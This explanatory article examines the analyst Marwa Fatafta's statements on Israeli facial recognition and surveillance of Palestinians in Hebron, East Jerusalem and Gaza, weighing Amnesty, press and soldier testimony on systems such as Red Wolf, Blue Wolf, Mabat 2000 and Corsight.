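# Marwa Fatafta on facial recognition and automated surveillance of Palestinians

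## Who is Marwa Fatafta, and what has she said about surveillance of Palestinians?

Marwa Fatafta is a Palestinian writer and policy analyst who works on digital rights, the field that applies human rights such as privacy and free expression to technology. Since at least 2017 she has written about how Israel watches Palestinians, first through their Facebook accounts and later through databases, cameras and military software. This surveillance includes facial recognition, software that turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with stored faces. Amnesty International and several news organisations have reported its use in Hebron, East Jerusalem and Gaza. Fatafta mostly interprets that reporting rather than doing her own, and she uses it to argue that governments should ban biometric mass surveillance, the indiscriminate collection or matching of bodily data across a whole population.

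Marwa Fatafta is policy and advocacy director for the Middle East and North Africa at Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, according to her staff page, Access Now's *Marwa Fatafta*. She gave the same title on the podcast Computer Says Maybe in June 2026. She is also a policy analyst at Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian think tank. According to her Al-Shabaka author page, she is based in Berlin and previously worked at the secretariat of Transparency International, the anti-corruption group. The page still lists her as Access Now's policy manager, a title she held in 2022. She has a master's degree in international relations from Syracuse University, where she was a Fulbright scholar, and another in development and governance from the University of Duisburg-Essen.

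Facial recognition is a small part of her work. In 2026 Access Now listed under her name a report on internet shutdowns (at least 52 in 15 countries of the region during 2025), an investigation of hackers who targeted Egyptian journalists, and letters pressing Microsoft about the Israeli military's use of its cloud. Earlier items on the list concern Tunisia's biometric identity cards and Amazon's plans in Saudi Arabia. She also criticises governments other than Israel's. In January 2025 Access Now listed under her name a demand that the Palestinian Authority, which runs parts of the West Bank, stop blocking Al Jazeera's websites.

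### Her main statements, in order

- October 2017: with Nadim Nashif, who directs the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, she wrote Al-Shabaka's *Surveillance of Palestinians and the Fight for Digital Rights*, which is mainly about Israeli monitoring of social media but lists CCTV and biometric data collection among the newer tools.
- About the start of October 2022: she told Frankie Vetch, in *Israel uses Palestine as a lab to test surveillance tech*, an interview for the news site Coda Story, that most or all of Israel's exported surveillance technology stems from the occupied territories.
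- 9 May 2024: she and Daniel Leufer published Access Now's *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence*, an essay on Israeli military AI in Gaza that ends in a call for bans.
- June 2025: she spoke on a panel in Mexico City that Computer Says Maybe recorded and released as a podcast episode.
- 26 October 2025: Fatafta (2025), in *AI for War*, a policy brief for Al-Shabaka, set out the case against the American technology companies that supply the Israeli military.
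- 15 June 2026: Access Now published a joint statement on AI in warfare, which she had helped to shape.
- 17 June 2026: Access Now and other groups issued Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), after a cyberattack exposed the aid records of 600,000 households in Gaza.

These texts differ in how directly they record Fatafta's own words. The interview and the panel are in her words, though Vetch edited the interview for length and clarity. She wrote the 2024 essay with Leufer. *Stop Killer AI* (2024), an interactive graphic by Visualizing Palestine, quotes the essay under both names but misspells his. The aid-data statement was signed by organisations and a handful of academics, and Fatafta is not among the individual signatories. Access Now lists the statement on her page, so it is fair to treat it as part of her work, but quotations from it are the coalition's words rather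 than hers.

Fatafta calls Israel's campaign in Gaza a genocide, and Amnesty calls Israel's treatment of Palestinians apartheid. Israel rejects both charges.

### Her part in the Amnesty report

Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) is the most detailed public account of facial recognition in Hebron and East Jerusalem. Fatafta did not write it, but Amnesty thanks her in the acknowledgements as one of the "experts and activists" on an advisory committee that acted as a sounding board. The same list includes Human Rights Watch and Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli army veterans who collect soldiers' testimony.

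The committee, which Amnesty set up in early 2022 with about half a dozen researchers, influenced the research. Amnesty credits it with helping to formulate the research questions, find potential witnesses and partners, and deal with ethical and security problems. Amnesty credits the group as a whole, so Fatafta's own share is unknown. Amnesty conducted the interviews and field visits and drew the conclusions, which Matt Mahmoudi, an Amnesty researcher, presented to the press, for instance on Democracy Now!.

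As a member of the committee, Fatafta advised the people who produced Amnesty's report, so she is not an independent source for its findings if she repeats them. This is no reason to doubt the findings, which depend on Amnesty's own evidence.

### What she has said about Hebron and its cameras

Reporting on Hebron repeatedly mentions three systems: Wolf Pack, a military database on Palestinians; Blue Wolf, a phone app soldiers use to look people up; and Red Wolf, a facial recognition system at checkpoints. Fatafta does not name any of them in the statements listed above. No other public comment by her on Blue Wolf, Red Wolf or Hebron's facial recognition cameras has been found in English or Arabic.

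One would most expect to find such a comment in the Mexico City panel, where Fatafta appeared with Mahmoudi. She spoke first and told the audience that he would cover the development of the technologies. He then discussed Wolf Pack, the camera network in Jerusalem's Old City, Blue Wolf and Red Wolf in turn. Every detail about those systems in the episode comes from him, though a careless reader could attribute them to her.

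Fatafta said she comes from a village near Hebron. She described surveillance as a way for an occupying power to create an "omnipresence", so that people feel watched all the time and become careful about whom they talk to and what they say. The producers' notes to the episode, Computer Says Maybe's *AI in Gaza*, describe this as living in a "panopticon", after the prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is looking, but she did not use that word in her remarks. Her account is useful evidence of how surveillance feels to someone from the area, though it cannot show which cameras recognise faces or what happens to the data afterwards.

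Fatafta has commented directly on one device in Hebron, a gun turret that the Israeli army mounted above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in September 2022. In a tweet that the EurAsian Times reproduced, she called it "an AI-powered automatic weapon". In another, which prompted the Coda Story interview, she wrote that Palestinians are "a surveillance testing lab in every sense of the word". The army said it was piloting approved crowd-dispersal methods that did not include live fire, according to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, as cited by the EurAsian Times. Two months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) described similar turrets over the Al Arub refugee camp, where witnesses said they fired tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. Fatafta's tweet did not make clear whether the Hebron gun chose its own targets, as "automatic" can suggest,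 or was operated by a soldier, as "remote-controlled" implies. A gun turret is also not a facial recognition system, and the tweet is not evidence that one was running at that checkpoint.

Her writing comes closest to the subject in one clause of the 2024 essay, where she and Leufer say that the ground invasion of Gaza let Israel expand biometric surveillance "already deployed in the West Bank and East Jerusalem". They don't name any system or checkpoint. The 2025 brief is about cloud computing, intercepted phone calls and targeting software. In the June 2026 podcast, she used "datafication of Palestinians" to mean that the military turns individual habits and social ties into records, but her examples were again phone calls and targeting.

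### Who controls Hebron, East Jerusalem and Gaza

Fatafta told the Mexico City audience that her reality as a Palestinian from the West Bank differs from that of people in Gaza. The technology also differs between the two areas. The occupied Palestinian territory consists of the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, and the Gaza Strip, and different Israeli bodies operate in each part. In a 2024 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found Israel's presence in the territory unlawful.

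Hebron is a Palestinian city in the southern West Bank that a 1997 agreement split into two sectors. The Palestinian Authority administers the larger one, H1. Israel kept full military and administrative control of H2, which contains the Old City and at least seven Israeli settlement enclaves. H2 is roughly a fifth of the city, according to the arts initiative Artists + Allies x Hebron in *Counter-Surveillance*. Amnesty puts H2's population at some 33,000 Palestinians and 850 settlers. The Palestinians there live under the Civil Administration, which is part of Israel's defence ministry. Shuhada Street, where the army mounted the gun, runs through H2.

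Israeli police are the main operator of surveillance systems in East Jerusalem, including Mabat 2000, the camera network in the Old City. Israel captured East Jerusalem in 1967 and formalised its annexation in a 1980 law. Amnesty and most governments regard the annexation as illegal. A Palestinian who travels from Hebron to Jerusalem passes from the army's systems to those of the police, who are under a different ministry, so evidence about one set of systems does not automatically apply to the other.

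Hamas ran the government in Gaza when the war began in October 2023, while Israel enforced a blockade from outside. Israeli ground forces then invaded, and the areas they held shifted as the war went on. In *Gaza*, Human Rights Watch treats Israel as an occupying power in the territory, with a duty to respect Palestinians' privacy when it uses digital tools. Amnesty left Gaza out of its 2023 report, partly for security reasons and partly because its researchers could not get meaningful access to information. The report therefore cannot support any claim about facial recognition in Gaza.

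### How facial recognition works

A camera on a wall only records pictures. To recognise anyone, software has to do three more things.

The software first finds a face in the image, then crops and straightens it so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly the same place each time. A neural network converts the crop into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a template. The individual numbers have no plain meaning, such as the width of a nose. Engineers train the network on very large sets of photographs, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people don't. The software then compares the new template with a stored one and calculates a similarity score. A common method treats the two lists as arrows in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and lower scores mean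 the faces are less alike.

The score is a matter of degree, because two photographs of the same person always differ a little. Somebody has to choose the match threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. Suppose the operator sets it at 0.6. A resident whose new picture scores 0.7 against the stored one is recognised. On a dark evening, with a scarf over the chin, the same resident might score 0.5, and the software would fail to recognise them. The operator could lower the threshold to 0.45 to catch such cases, but then more strangers who look alike would also count as matches. Better software reduces both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other, so whoever sets it decides which error the people in front of the camera will face more often.

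How much a false match matters depends on how many faces the software compares. Verification is a one-to-one check that a face matches the identity a person presents. Some checkpoints between the West Bank and Israel work this way. WLRN, an American public radio station, reported that Palestinians put an electronic identity card on a sensor, look into a small camera and walk through when the panels open. They know they are being checked. Identification is a one-to-many search for a face in a database. It requires no card or cooperation, so an operator can run it on passers-by without their knowledge.

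False matches also become more likely when software searches a database instead of checking one person's identity. Suppose, for illustration, that software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. At a verification gate, someone carrying another person's card would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through. If the same software searched a database of 33,000 faces, about the number of Palestinians in H2, for someone who is not in it, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^33,000, or about 28%, assuming the comparisons are independent. With a million faces in the database, the operator should expect around ten false matches for every such search. Operators can raise the match threshold to compensate, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

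Amnesty draws the same legal line between identification and verification. Its report covers only identification, which Amnesty considers a form of mass surveillance and incompatible with human rights law under any circumstances. The line is less firm in practice, because a verification gate needs a reference image of everyone who uses it, and if the authorities store those images centrally, they can later search them for a face from a street camera. Some of the critics WLRN quoted objected to the verification gates too, although the gates had shortened the queues.

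A facial recognition match gives the operator only a probable name. What a soldier does next depends on the file attached to that name and on whether the soldier is free to override the system.

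## How do the systems in Hebron and East Jerusalem work?

Checkpoint 56 stands on Shuhada Street in Hebron, between Israeli-controlled H2 and the sector the Palestinian Authority runs. Palestinians who live just past it, in the Tel Rumeida neighbourhood, have to go through it to reach work, school, shops and medical care. Settlers use other roads. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that soldiers at the checkpoint use the Red Wolf system, and pieced together how it works from residents' and soldiers' accounts.

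### A resident at the checkpoint

A resident on the way home comes to a tall barrier with two turnstiles. Amnesty's researchers counted at least 24 cameras and other sensors on the outside. An Israeli commander who served in Hebron told Breaking the Silence, the veterans' group, that there are about ten more cameras inside. While the barrier holds the resident in place, these cameras photograph their face. Software compares the picture with stored faces, all of them Palestinian, and shows the result on a soldier's computer. The commander said someone who comes through often is "already lit green" before showing an identity card. If the records contain nothing about arrest or questioning, the resident can go on to the exit turnstile.

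This is identification rather than verification, because the resident presents nothing for the software to check the face against. Safaa, a single mother in Tel Rumeida, told Amnesty that soldiers say who she is before she shows any papers. Hamad, another resident, described the same thing. (Both names are pseudonyms.)

The sources are less clear about what happens when the software doesn't recognise a face. The commander said that a soldier can open the photograph afterwards and enter the person's ID, so that the system recognises the face next time. Amnesty adds that Red Wolf enrols new faces without people's knowledge or consent. Its full report says the system "may" deny an unknown person entry, while the accompanying press release, Amnesty International's *Israel/OPT* (2023), says they "will be denied passage".

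The full report's wording fits the evidence better. Eyad, who lives in H2, said that soldiers can tell residents their names are not in the database and stop them from going home, so in his account a soldier still makes the refusal. Amnesty also says the system may decide automatically, but it bases this on five people who suspected that facial recognition determined whether they could pass. None of the soldiers it quotes describes a turnstile blocking someone automatically.

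It is also unclear when Red Wolf was first used. Amnesty describes it as new in 2022, but dates the commander's testimony to 2020 in its footnotes. By 2019, the UN's humanitarian office had counted six checkpoints in H2 with turnstiles, metal detectors and facial recognition. Residents and aid workers said that soldiers summoned people to Checkpoint 56 that year to photograph them, and that those who refused lost access to their homes. Red Wolf may therefore be a newer version of an older system, or the older system itself, whose name outsiders learned later.

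### The database and the phone app

The Wolf Pack database covers Palestinians in the West Bank. According to soldiers' accounts and press reports that Amnesty collected, it includes their names, addresses, photographs, relatives, permits and number plates, and shows whether the authorities want to arrest them. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency, has access to the database and shares control of the information.

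*Algorithmic State Violence*, a 2023 article by the anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend based on fieldwork in Israel and the West Bank, describes how soldiers used to check these records by phone. After stopping someone, a soldier called an operations room, which passed the person's details to a brigade, where somebody checked them with a district office. This took 20 to 30 minutes, while the person waited under armed guard. With the Blue Wolf app, a soldier scans an identity card or photographs a face with a phone or tablet and gets the record at once. The soldier also sees a colour, which is red for detain, yellow for delay and green for let go.

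Even a quick face scan can lead to harm for the person scanned. On 11 June 2022, a soldier used a phone to scan the face of a member of Youth Against Settlements, a Palestinian activist group in Hebron, who was guiding a tour. The activist told Amnesty that the soldier then put them in plastic handcuffs, took them into an abandoned house and threatened to kill them. The soldier apparently had the right person. Issa Amro, the group's co-founder, told Goodfriend that Blue Wolf wrongly identified a 13-year-old girl as a security threat on her way home from school, and that soldiers held her for five hours. Amro's account is second-hand, and neither Goodfriend nor Amnesty has an error rate for Blue Wolf.

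Hebron also has many cameras that may not use facial recognition. One resident told The Washington Post that there was a camera about every 100 metres in his quarter. The army calls its programme there a "smart city", and part of it detects unusual movement and sound. A resident also told the Post that soldiers came after his daughter dropped a teaspoon from a balcony. Goodfriend writes that facial recognition cameras across the Old City connect to Blue Wolf, but Amnesty's inventory of equipment in Hebron mentions facial recognition only for the cameras at checkpoints.

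### Which connections are documented

Soldiers who used the Blue Wolf app said it draws on Wolf Pack. Amnesty's evidence for the app includes testimonies from four soldiers, press reports and an instructional video in which Israeli security forces acknowledged that the app exists. At the time of Amnesty's report, the forces had not officially confirmed that it uses facial recognition.

Amnesty infers that Red Wolf is linked to Wolf Pack and Blue Wolf. It reasons that Wolf Pack and the Blue Wolf photographs appear to be the main up-to-date records on Palestinians, and that Red Wolf brings up similar information, so there is a "high likelihood" that the systems are connected. In a later chapter, Amnesty states as fact that data flows in both directions. Goodfriend then cites the report for the claim that Red Wolf enrols people in Wolf Pack.

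The inference is reasonable, since soldiers at a checkpoint need to know whether the army is looking for someone. But a resident passing through the turnstile couldn't tell a shared database from a separate one into which the army copied records from time to time. If the systems share one live database, a photograph that a patrol takes of someone in a village could be used to identify them in Hebron the same day, and an error in their record would appear at every checkpoint.

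### How soldiers collected the photographs

The Washington Post revealed Blue Wolf on 8 November 2021 in an investigation that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted. The Post reported that the military had rolled out the programme over the previous two years. According to Daily Sabah, the Post relied on six former soldiers who spoke anonymously either to the newspaper or to Breaking the Silence. Levy (2021) reported in *Israel expands use of facial recognition tools in West Bank* that the military presented the system as another step in its fight against terrorism.

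The soldiers described few limits on whom they photographed. A first sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 said that patrols did not need to see anything suspicious before photographing someone, because "the point was to take photos". Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Using Facial Recognition Surveillance in Palestinian City* reported that Ori Givati, Breaking the Silence's advocacy director, told the news agency AFP that soldiers photographed every Palestinian they saw, in substance calling the choice of people "completely arbitrary".

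Commanders made the work a contest. Two soldiers who served in Hebron in 2020 said that the app ranked units by how many faces they captured, that the top score appeared to exceed 1,000 a week, and that the winning battalion got prizes. Goodfriend mentions a movie night off base as one reward. Other targets in the same article range from ten matches on a single outing to 1,500 a week. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in March 2022 that soldiers had to add 50 Palestinians to the database every shift. The checkpoint commander described a similar competition at the checkpoint over who could enter the most new names.

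These figures come from different units and times, so they can't be added up. The Post reported only that the total was at least "well into the thousands". Still, a unit taking 1,000 photographs a week would reach 33,000, the number of Palestinians in H2, in about eight months, though many would be of people it had already photographed.

One soldier told Breaking the Silence that an assertive squad commander photographed people even when they refused. In September 2021 the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem obtained video of soldiers lining up a family, including children, outside their home in Hebron to photograph them.

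Soldiers say that they "teach" the system. Amnesty takes this to mean that they train its algorithm, but they may only be adding reference faces to its database. Once a soldier attaches an ID to a photograph, the software can recognise that person without any change to its neural network. The testimony doesn't show whether a supplier also used the pictures to improve the software, a question that matters for the claim that Palestinians serve as a test population.

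### Mabat 2000 in East Jerusalem

In Jerusalem's Old City, the police watch people in the street instead of stopping them at a turnstile. They set up the Mabat 2000 camera network shortly before 2000 to cover as many streets and alleys as possible. In 2017 the authorities began planning to add face and object recognition, predictive tools and watch lists, which alert officers when someone on the list walks past. According to Who Profits, a research group that tracks companies involved in the occupation, the government allocated 400 million shekels (about $114 million) to expand the network.

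Published camera counts vary widely. Who Profits wrote in 2022 that 400 cameras in the Old City sent live pictures to a police command centre. The Jerusalem municipality had confirmed 1,000 cameras in 2020, and Amnesty International's press release puts the number across the Old City in the thousands. These figures probably cover different areas and owners. The municipality said 100 of its cameras were connected to servers that could analyse the data. It described detecting objects and unusual activity, but did not mention faces.

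A police commander claimed in 2015 that Mabat 2000 had a 95% identification rate. Amnesty repeats the figure but cites no test to support it and gives no rate of false matches. The claim predates the planned upgrade, so it may not refer to facial recognition.

Amnesty did its own camera survey in May 2022. Its researchers carried a 360-degree camera with GPS on two walks, one from the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood to Damascus Gate and one from Damascus Gate through the Old City to the Armenian quarter. They estimated that there were one or two CCTV cameras every five metres. That estimate applies to the streets they walked, not to the whole ten square kilometres that Amnesty says the survey covered.

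Researchers from Tampere University in Finland estimated that the number of cameras in Wadi Hilweh, part of the Silwan neighbourhood south of the Old City, rose from 60 in 2008 to 243 in December 2022. Jawad Siyam, who directs a community centre there, put the number above 500. Settlers and private guards operate some of these cameras, but Siyam said the police can get the footage.

A survey like this can establish that a camera exists and often who made it, but not whether the software behind it recognises faces. For that, Amnesty relies on the upgrade plans, earlier reporting and people's experiences. Siyam said that police often wait a few days after a protest, then arrest people whose faces they have identified. Officers could identify them with facial recognition or by watching the recordings themselves. Amnesty also verified 15 videos of detentions in which officers appeared to use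 surveillance technology. In one, an officer with a tablet asks a Palestinian man to take off his cap. The officer appears to be scanning the man's face, but with a handheld device, so the video is weak evidence that the cameras on the walls recognise faces.

A Palestinian journalist told Amnesty that demonstrations on the steps of Damascus Gate had clearly declined since the authorities put up a watchtower and checkpoint there in 2018, apart from the unrest of April and May 2021. People expected the cameras to record their faces and the police to arrest them later. They also faced armed officers, so the decline can't be attributed to facial recognition alone.

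### Who made the cameras

Amnesty could not establish who supplies the facial recognition software. It did identify two camera makers in East Jerusalem:

- Hikvision, a Chinese company. Researchers saw dozens of its cameras in the Old City, and the Tampere team recorded at least 37 in Silwan, some belonging to the police and others to settlers. According to the company's marketing, some of the models recognise faces themselves or can connect to software that does.
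- TKH Security, a Dutch company. Researchers found one of its cameras on police infrastructure near Damascus Gate, and others in the Old City under its own name and its Grundig brand.

Hikvision had not replied to Amnesty's questions when the report came out. TKH's chief executive said the company had done no business with Mal-Tech, its former Israeli distributor, since 28 August 2019. The chief executive also said TKH had no access to the devices or their data and no direct business relationship with the Israeli security forces. This does not rule out an indirect relationship, because a distributor could have sold the cameras to the police before TKH stopped doing business with it. TKH did not answer further questions about this, and Mal-Tech did not reply.

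The brand of a camera is weak evidence of how the police use it. Amnesty says it is concerned that both makers' products could work with Mabat 2000, but it does not claim to have shown that they do.

### The checks at crossings into Israel

Palestinians who travel from the West Bank to jobs in Israel pass through a different kind of system, the verification gates at the crossings. Goodfriend writes that Israel introduced biometric cards for labourers from Gaza in 1999, and that by 2004 all Palestinian workers from Gaza and the West Bank carried them. Israel added face cameras at the major crossings in 2019. Red Wolf, by contrast, can identify H2 residents as they move around their own city.

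The crossings began to change around 2024. The New Arab reported that MadEye, a three-year-old company that had not disclosed its funding, had a contract to supply facial recognition software for every checkpoint where people enter or leave the West Bank. According to the company's filings, the software can also scan fingerprints, retinas and palms. Israel had not disclosed how it would use the data, so it is impossible to tell whether the new gates only verify travellers or also search for their faces in a wider database.

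### How good the evidence is

No outside researcher has examined the software. Amnesty's account is based on interviews, site visits, published material and soldiers' testimony. In May and June 2022, its researchers interviewed 21 people in person, seven in Hebron and 14 in East Jerusalem. They looked for people who lived with surveillance every day, so the interviews help show how the systems affect people but can't show how common each experience is. Amnesty did not systematically survey the cameras in Hebron because it feared for its staff's safety.

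All the soldiers' testimony came through Breaking the Silence, which opposes the occupation and chose what to share. The main witness on Red Wolf is the checkpoint commander. Amnesty says two unconnected members of the military corroborated the commander's account. Three soldiers are enough to make the basic procedure credible, especially since residents describe the same thing. But the soldiers are unlikely to know the match threshold, how long the army keeps photographs or which company wrote the code.

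Goodfriend's fieldwork in 2021 and 2022 supports much of this, though the article shares some sources with the earlier accounts. It cites several of the Breaking the Silence testimonies that Amnesty also uses, and Amro, one of its main interviewees, had worked with both Breaking the Silence and the Post on the original story. Its interviews with other residents are new evidence. Samira (a pseudonym) said that the army put cameras on her roof in early 2021 and that soldiers now walk through her living room to maintain them. She said they once took the door off its hinges when nobody was home.

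Samira's experience goes against the claim of Dany Tirza, a retired Israeli general, who told Goodfriend that biometrics let the army find the right people "and leave everyone else alone". Tirza founded a biometric surveillance company, so he has a commercial interest in that view. Another resident, Amahl, had heard rumours that the cameras could record her even behind closed curtains. Such rumours are good evidence of fear, but not of what the cameras can do.

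Israel has said very little about these systems. Amnesty decided at the outset not to approach Israeli officials, because of possible leaks and risks to its researchers. It asked the state for a response on 19 April 2023, 13 days before publication, but had received none when the report came out. The military then said it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. That phrase neither confirms nor disputes any detail about Red Wolf.

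### Use since October 2023

Amnesty's fieldwork predates the war that began in October 2023. Al-Haq (2025), a Palestinian human rights organisation, covered the later period in a submission to the UN special rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly and association. It says Israel has intensified AI-assisted surveillance since the war began, including at checkpoints and protest sites such as Damascus Gate. It treats Red Wolf, Blue Wolf and Mabat 2000 as current, and asks for an immediate moratorium on all three. It also asks that Wolf Pack be destroyed after an independent audit.

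The submission is evidence that Al-Haq, an organisation based in the West Bank, considered the systems to be in use in November 2025. It is weaker evidence that their use has grown, because Al-Haq's published summary includes no camera counts or soldiers' testimony from after October 2023. Its account of the contests and the checkpoints also closely matches what Amnesty had reported two and a half years earlier.

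## What is known about facial recognition in Gaza, and what does Fatafta say about data collected there?

The main public account of facial recognition in Gaza is Frenkel's New York Times investigation, *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (March 2024). Before the war, Israel had no facial recognition in Gaza and followed Hamas through tapped phones, drone footage and hacked telecoms networks. It started using the technology there in late 2023 without announcing it. The programme was already public when Fatafta and Leufer wrote in May 2024 that the ground invasion had let Israel expand its biometric surveillance.

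Almost all the detail comes from Israeli intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers who spoke to Frenkel anonymously. Three said they came forward because they thought the programme misused time and resources, so they had reason to emphasise its failures but little reason to invent the programme itself.

### From the hostage search to the checkpoints

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Unit 8200, the cyber-intelligence division of Israeli military intelligence, had orders to draw up a "hit list" of Hamas members who took part, one officer said. The unit went through security camera footage and videos that Hamas had posted. The military then brought in Corsight, a facial recognition company based in Tel Aviv, and first used the technology in Gaza to look for hostages taken in the attack.

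Once ground troops were in Gaza, the military widened its search to anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups. Soldiers carried cameras equipped with the software and set up checkpoints on the main roads out of the fighting, where cameras scanned people's faces as they fled. One officer said the guidelines on whom to stop were deliberately broad. The military asked Palestinian prisoners to name people in their communities they believed belonged to Hamas, then searched for those people, hoping to learn more.

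Corsight advertises that its software needs to see less than half of a face, and its president wrote on LinkedIn that it could handle extreme angles, darkness and poor images. One officer told Frenkel that the software struggled with grainy footage and partly hidden faces, and that it wrongly linked some people to Hamas. Officers therefore added Google Photos, a free service that groups pictures of the same face. They uploaded a database of people they already knew and used the search function to find matches. One officer said Google matched faces better than the alternatives, but the military kept Corsight because its software could be customised.

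Four officers described Corsight's role, and three described the use of Google Photos. Only one officer described wrong matches, and that officer gave no error rate.

Some evidence also comes from the UN's humanitarian office, which reported on 23 November 2023 that displaced people had to show their IDs and "undergo what appears to be a facial recognition scan", according to an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. The UN's wording is cautious, presumably because someone watching a checkpoint can see a camera but not the software behind it.

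### What the army and the companies answered

An army spokesman declined to discuss intelligence capabilities, but said the military carries out necessary operations while trying to limit harm to uninvolved people. In *The Cost of Aid*, a legal analysis, Southey (2025) writes that the army "acknowledged" using Corsight and Google Photos. If this refers to the spokesman's reply, it is a mistake, because only anonymous officers acknowledged using them. Frenkel's article contains no reply from Corsight.

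Google said that Google Photos "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". This fits the officers' account, because they supplied the identities themselves. The Intercept's *Google Won't Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* pointed out that the product's rules forbid using it for activities that cause "serious and immediate harm to people". A Google spokesperson declined to say how the rule applied to the Israeli military. The Intercept also wrote that Google Photos helped to make the "hit list", which goes a little further than the original report. The officers mentioned the list and the software, but did not say that the software produced the list.

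In November 2026, The Guardian reported that the military had also used Amazon's technology. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, leaked documents and military sources in the investigation indicated that a military department called Rolling Stone had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud early in the war to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. The military reportedly used Rekognition to look for hostages and suspects.

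The number of photographs is larger than Gaza's population of just over two million. But the department's database also covers the West Bank, and one person may appear in many pictures, so we can't infer from the figure how many people the military could recognise. The army declined to discuss its operational contracts with The Jerusalem Post. Amazon's cloud division said it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers, which is not a denial. If the documents are genuine, they are better evidence than officers' recollections and suggest that the programme was larger than it had appeared in 2024.

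### The detention of Mosab Abu Toha

On 19 November 2023, Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet who writes for The New Yorker, reached a checkpoint on Gaza's central highway while trying to leave for Egypt with his family. Soldiers told him to step out of the crowd, and he put down the three-year-old son he was carrying. He had not shown any identification. The soldiers handcuffed him and sat him under a tent with several dozen other men, where he heard someone say that the army had used a "new technology" on the group. Within half an hour, soldiers called him by his full legal name.

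He told Frenkel that he was held for two days in an Israeli detention centre, where interrogators beat him. Soldiers then told him that his interrogation had been a "mistake". He had not known of any facial recognition programme, but three intelligence officials said that cameras had scanned his face and that software had found him on a list of wanted people.

The software seems to have recognised Abu Toha correctly, so more accurate software would still have picked him out. The problem was that he was on the list. Someone in Beit Lahia, where he lived, had named him as a Hamas operative, and the officers said his file contained no specific intelligence to explain the connection. Abu Toha says he has no connection to Hamas. The army said at the time that it had questioned him because of intelligence about contacts between several civilians and terror organisations.

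### Why a small error rate matters

The officer who described wrong matches said the software mistook other civilians for someone else. Even a very low rate of such errors can produce many wrongful stops if the army scans a whole population on the move.

In an example with invented numbers, cameras scan 100,000 people on a road, 50 of whom are on the wanted list. The software identifies 90% of those 50, which is 45 people, and misses the other five. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the remaining 99,950, which is about 100 people. Soldiers therefore stop about 145 people, fewer than a third of whom are on the list.

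A company could truthfully say that this software clears 99.9% of the people who aren't on the list, but most of the alarms are still false because so few people in the crowd are wanted. If there were 500 wanted people instead of 50, the software would catch 450 and still wrongly flag about 100 others, so roughly four out of five stops would be correct.

The example also depends on the list being accurate. If ten of the 50 names were there because of a bad tip, about nine of the 45 "correct" matches would be people in Abu Toha's position. Checking identity cards would catch many of the mistaken matches but would not help those nine. Mahmoudi, the Amnesty researcher, told Frenkel that soldiers were unlikely to question the technology when it identified someone as a member of an armed group.

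### Reports from the aid sites in 2025

The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an American organisation backed by Israel and the United States, opened food distribution sites in Gaza in late May 2025, after Israel had blocked aid for about eleven weeks. Before the sites opened, the trade publication Biometric Update reported an Israeli plan to require facial recognition in exchange for food, which a UNICEF spokesperson said "contravenes basic humanitarian principles". The foundation promised "no eligibility requirements" in its planning document, according to Global Voices' *A new aid regime for Gaza* (2025).

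Reuters (2025) reported that Israeli officials described screening as an advantage of the new system because it could exclude people with links to Hamas. Aid groups briefed on the plans said everyone who came for food would have to submit to facial recognition. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, Jake Wood, the foundation's first director, had written to Israel that the foundation would not share personally identifiable information about recipients. Wood resigned on 25 May, saying the organisation could not keep to humanitarian principles.

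Abu Ahmed, a father of seven, told Reuters that he and his children were hungry but he was afraid to go. He had heard that the company belonged to Israel, and Hamas had told people to stay away. Thousands of others went on 27 May, and images on social media showed large parts of the fence had come down in the crush. Staff probably could not have checked everyone at the entrance that day, though cameras could still have filmed them.

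Associated Press' *U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo* (2025), published in July, contained the first detailed claim that facial recognition was in use. The news agency spoke to two contractors from UG Solutions, which hired guards for the sites. Both said American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched live footage together in a control room on the Israeli side of the Kerem Shalom crossing. One contractor said some cameras had facial recognition software, which displayed the name and age of a "person of interest" if the system already had their information. The same contractor said staff had instructions to photograph anyone who looked "out of place", and that these pictures went into the database.

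The Associated Press could not independently verify this account. Its reporters saw live video streams labelled "analytics", which the contractor said were the ones with facial recognition, but that label could also describe software that counts people. They also saw an internal report by Safe Reach Solutions, the company that ran the sites, about a card with photographs, taken there, of persons of interest. The card is good evidence that staff were keeping track of particular people, but they could have made it without face-matching software.

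Safe Reach said it had never used biometrics and that accusations of intelligence gathering were false. The first statement contradicts the contractor's account, and the second is hard to reconcile with the card. An Israeli security official said only that the army had not developed or operated any screening systems inside the sites, which does not address what happened in the control room outside them. *'Blood for Food'*, by Poulson and Le Masurier, reports that in May an anonymous Safe Reach employee had told the Israeli outlet Shomrim that the surveillance was meant to keep groups such as Hamas from bringing weapons near the sites.

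The Algemeiner (2025) reported that the foundation accused the agency of relying on a "disgruntled former contractor" and said it was pursuing legal action. The foundation's denial, as reported by the Daily Herald, addressed the report's other allegation, that guards had used live ammunition and stun grenades around people seeking food. The claim about facial recognition therefore remains in dispute between one contractor and Safe Reach, and some documents fit the contractor's account but don't prove it.

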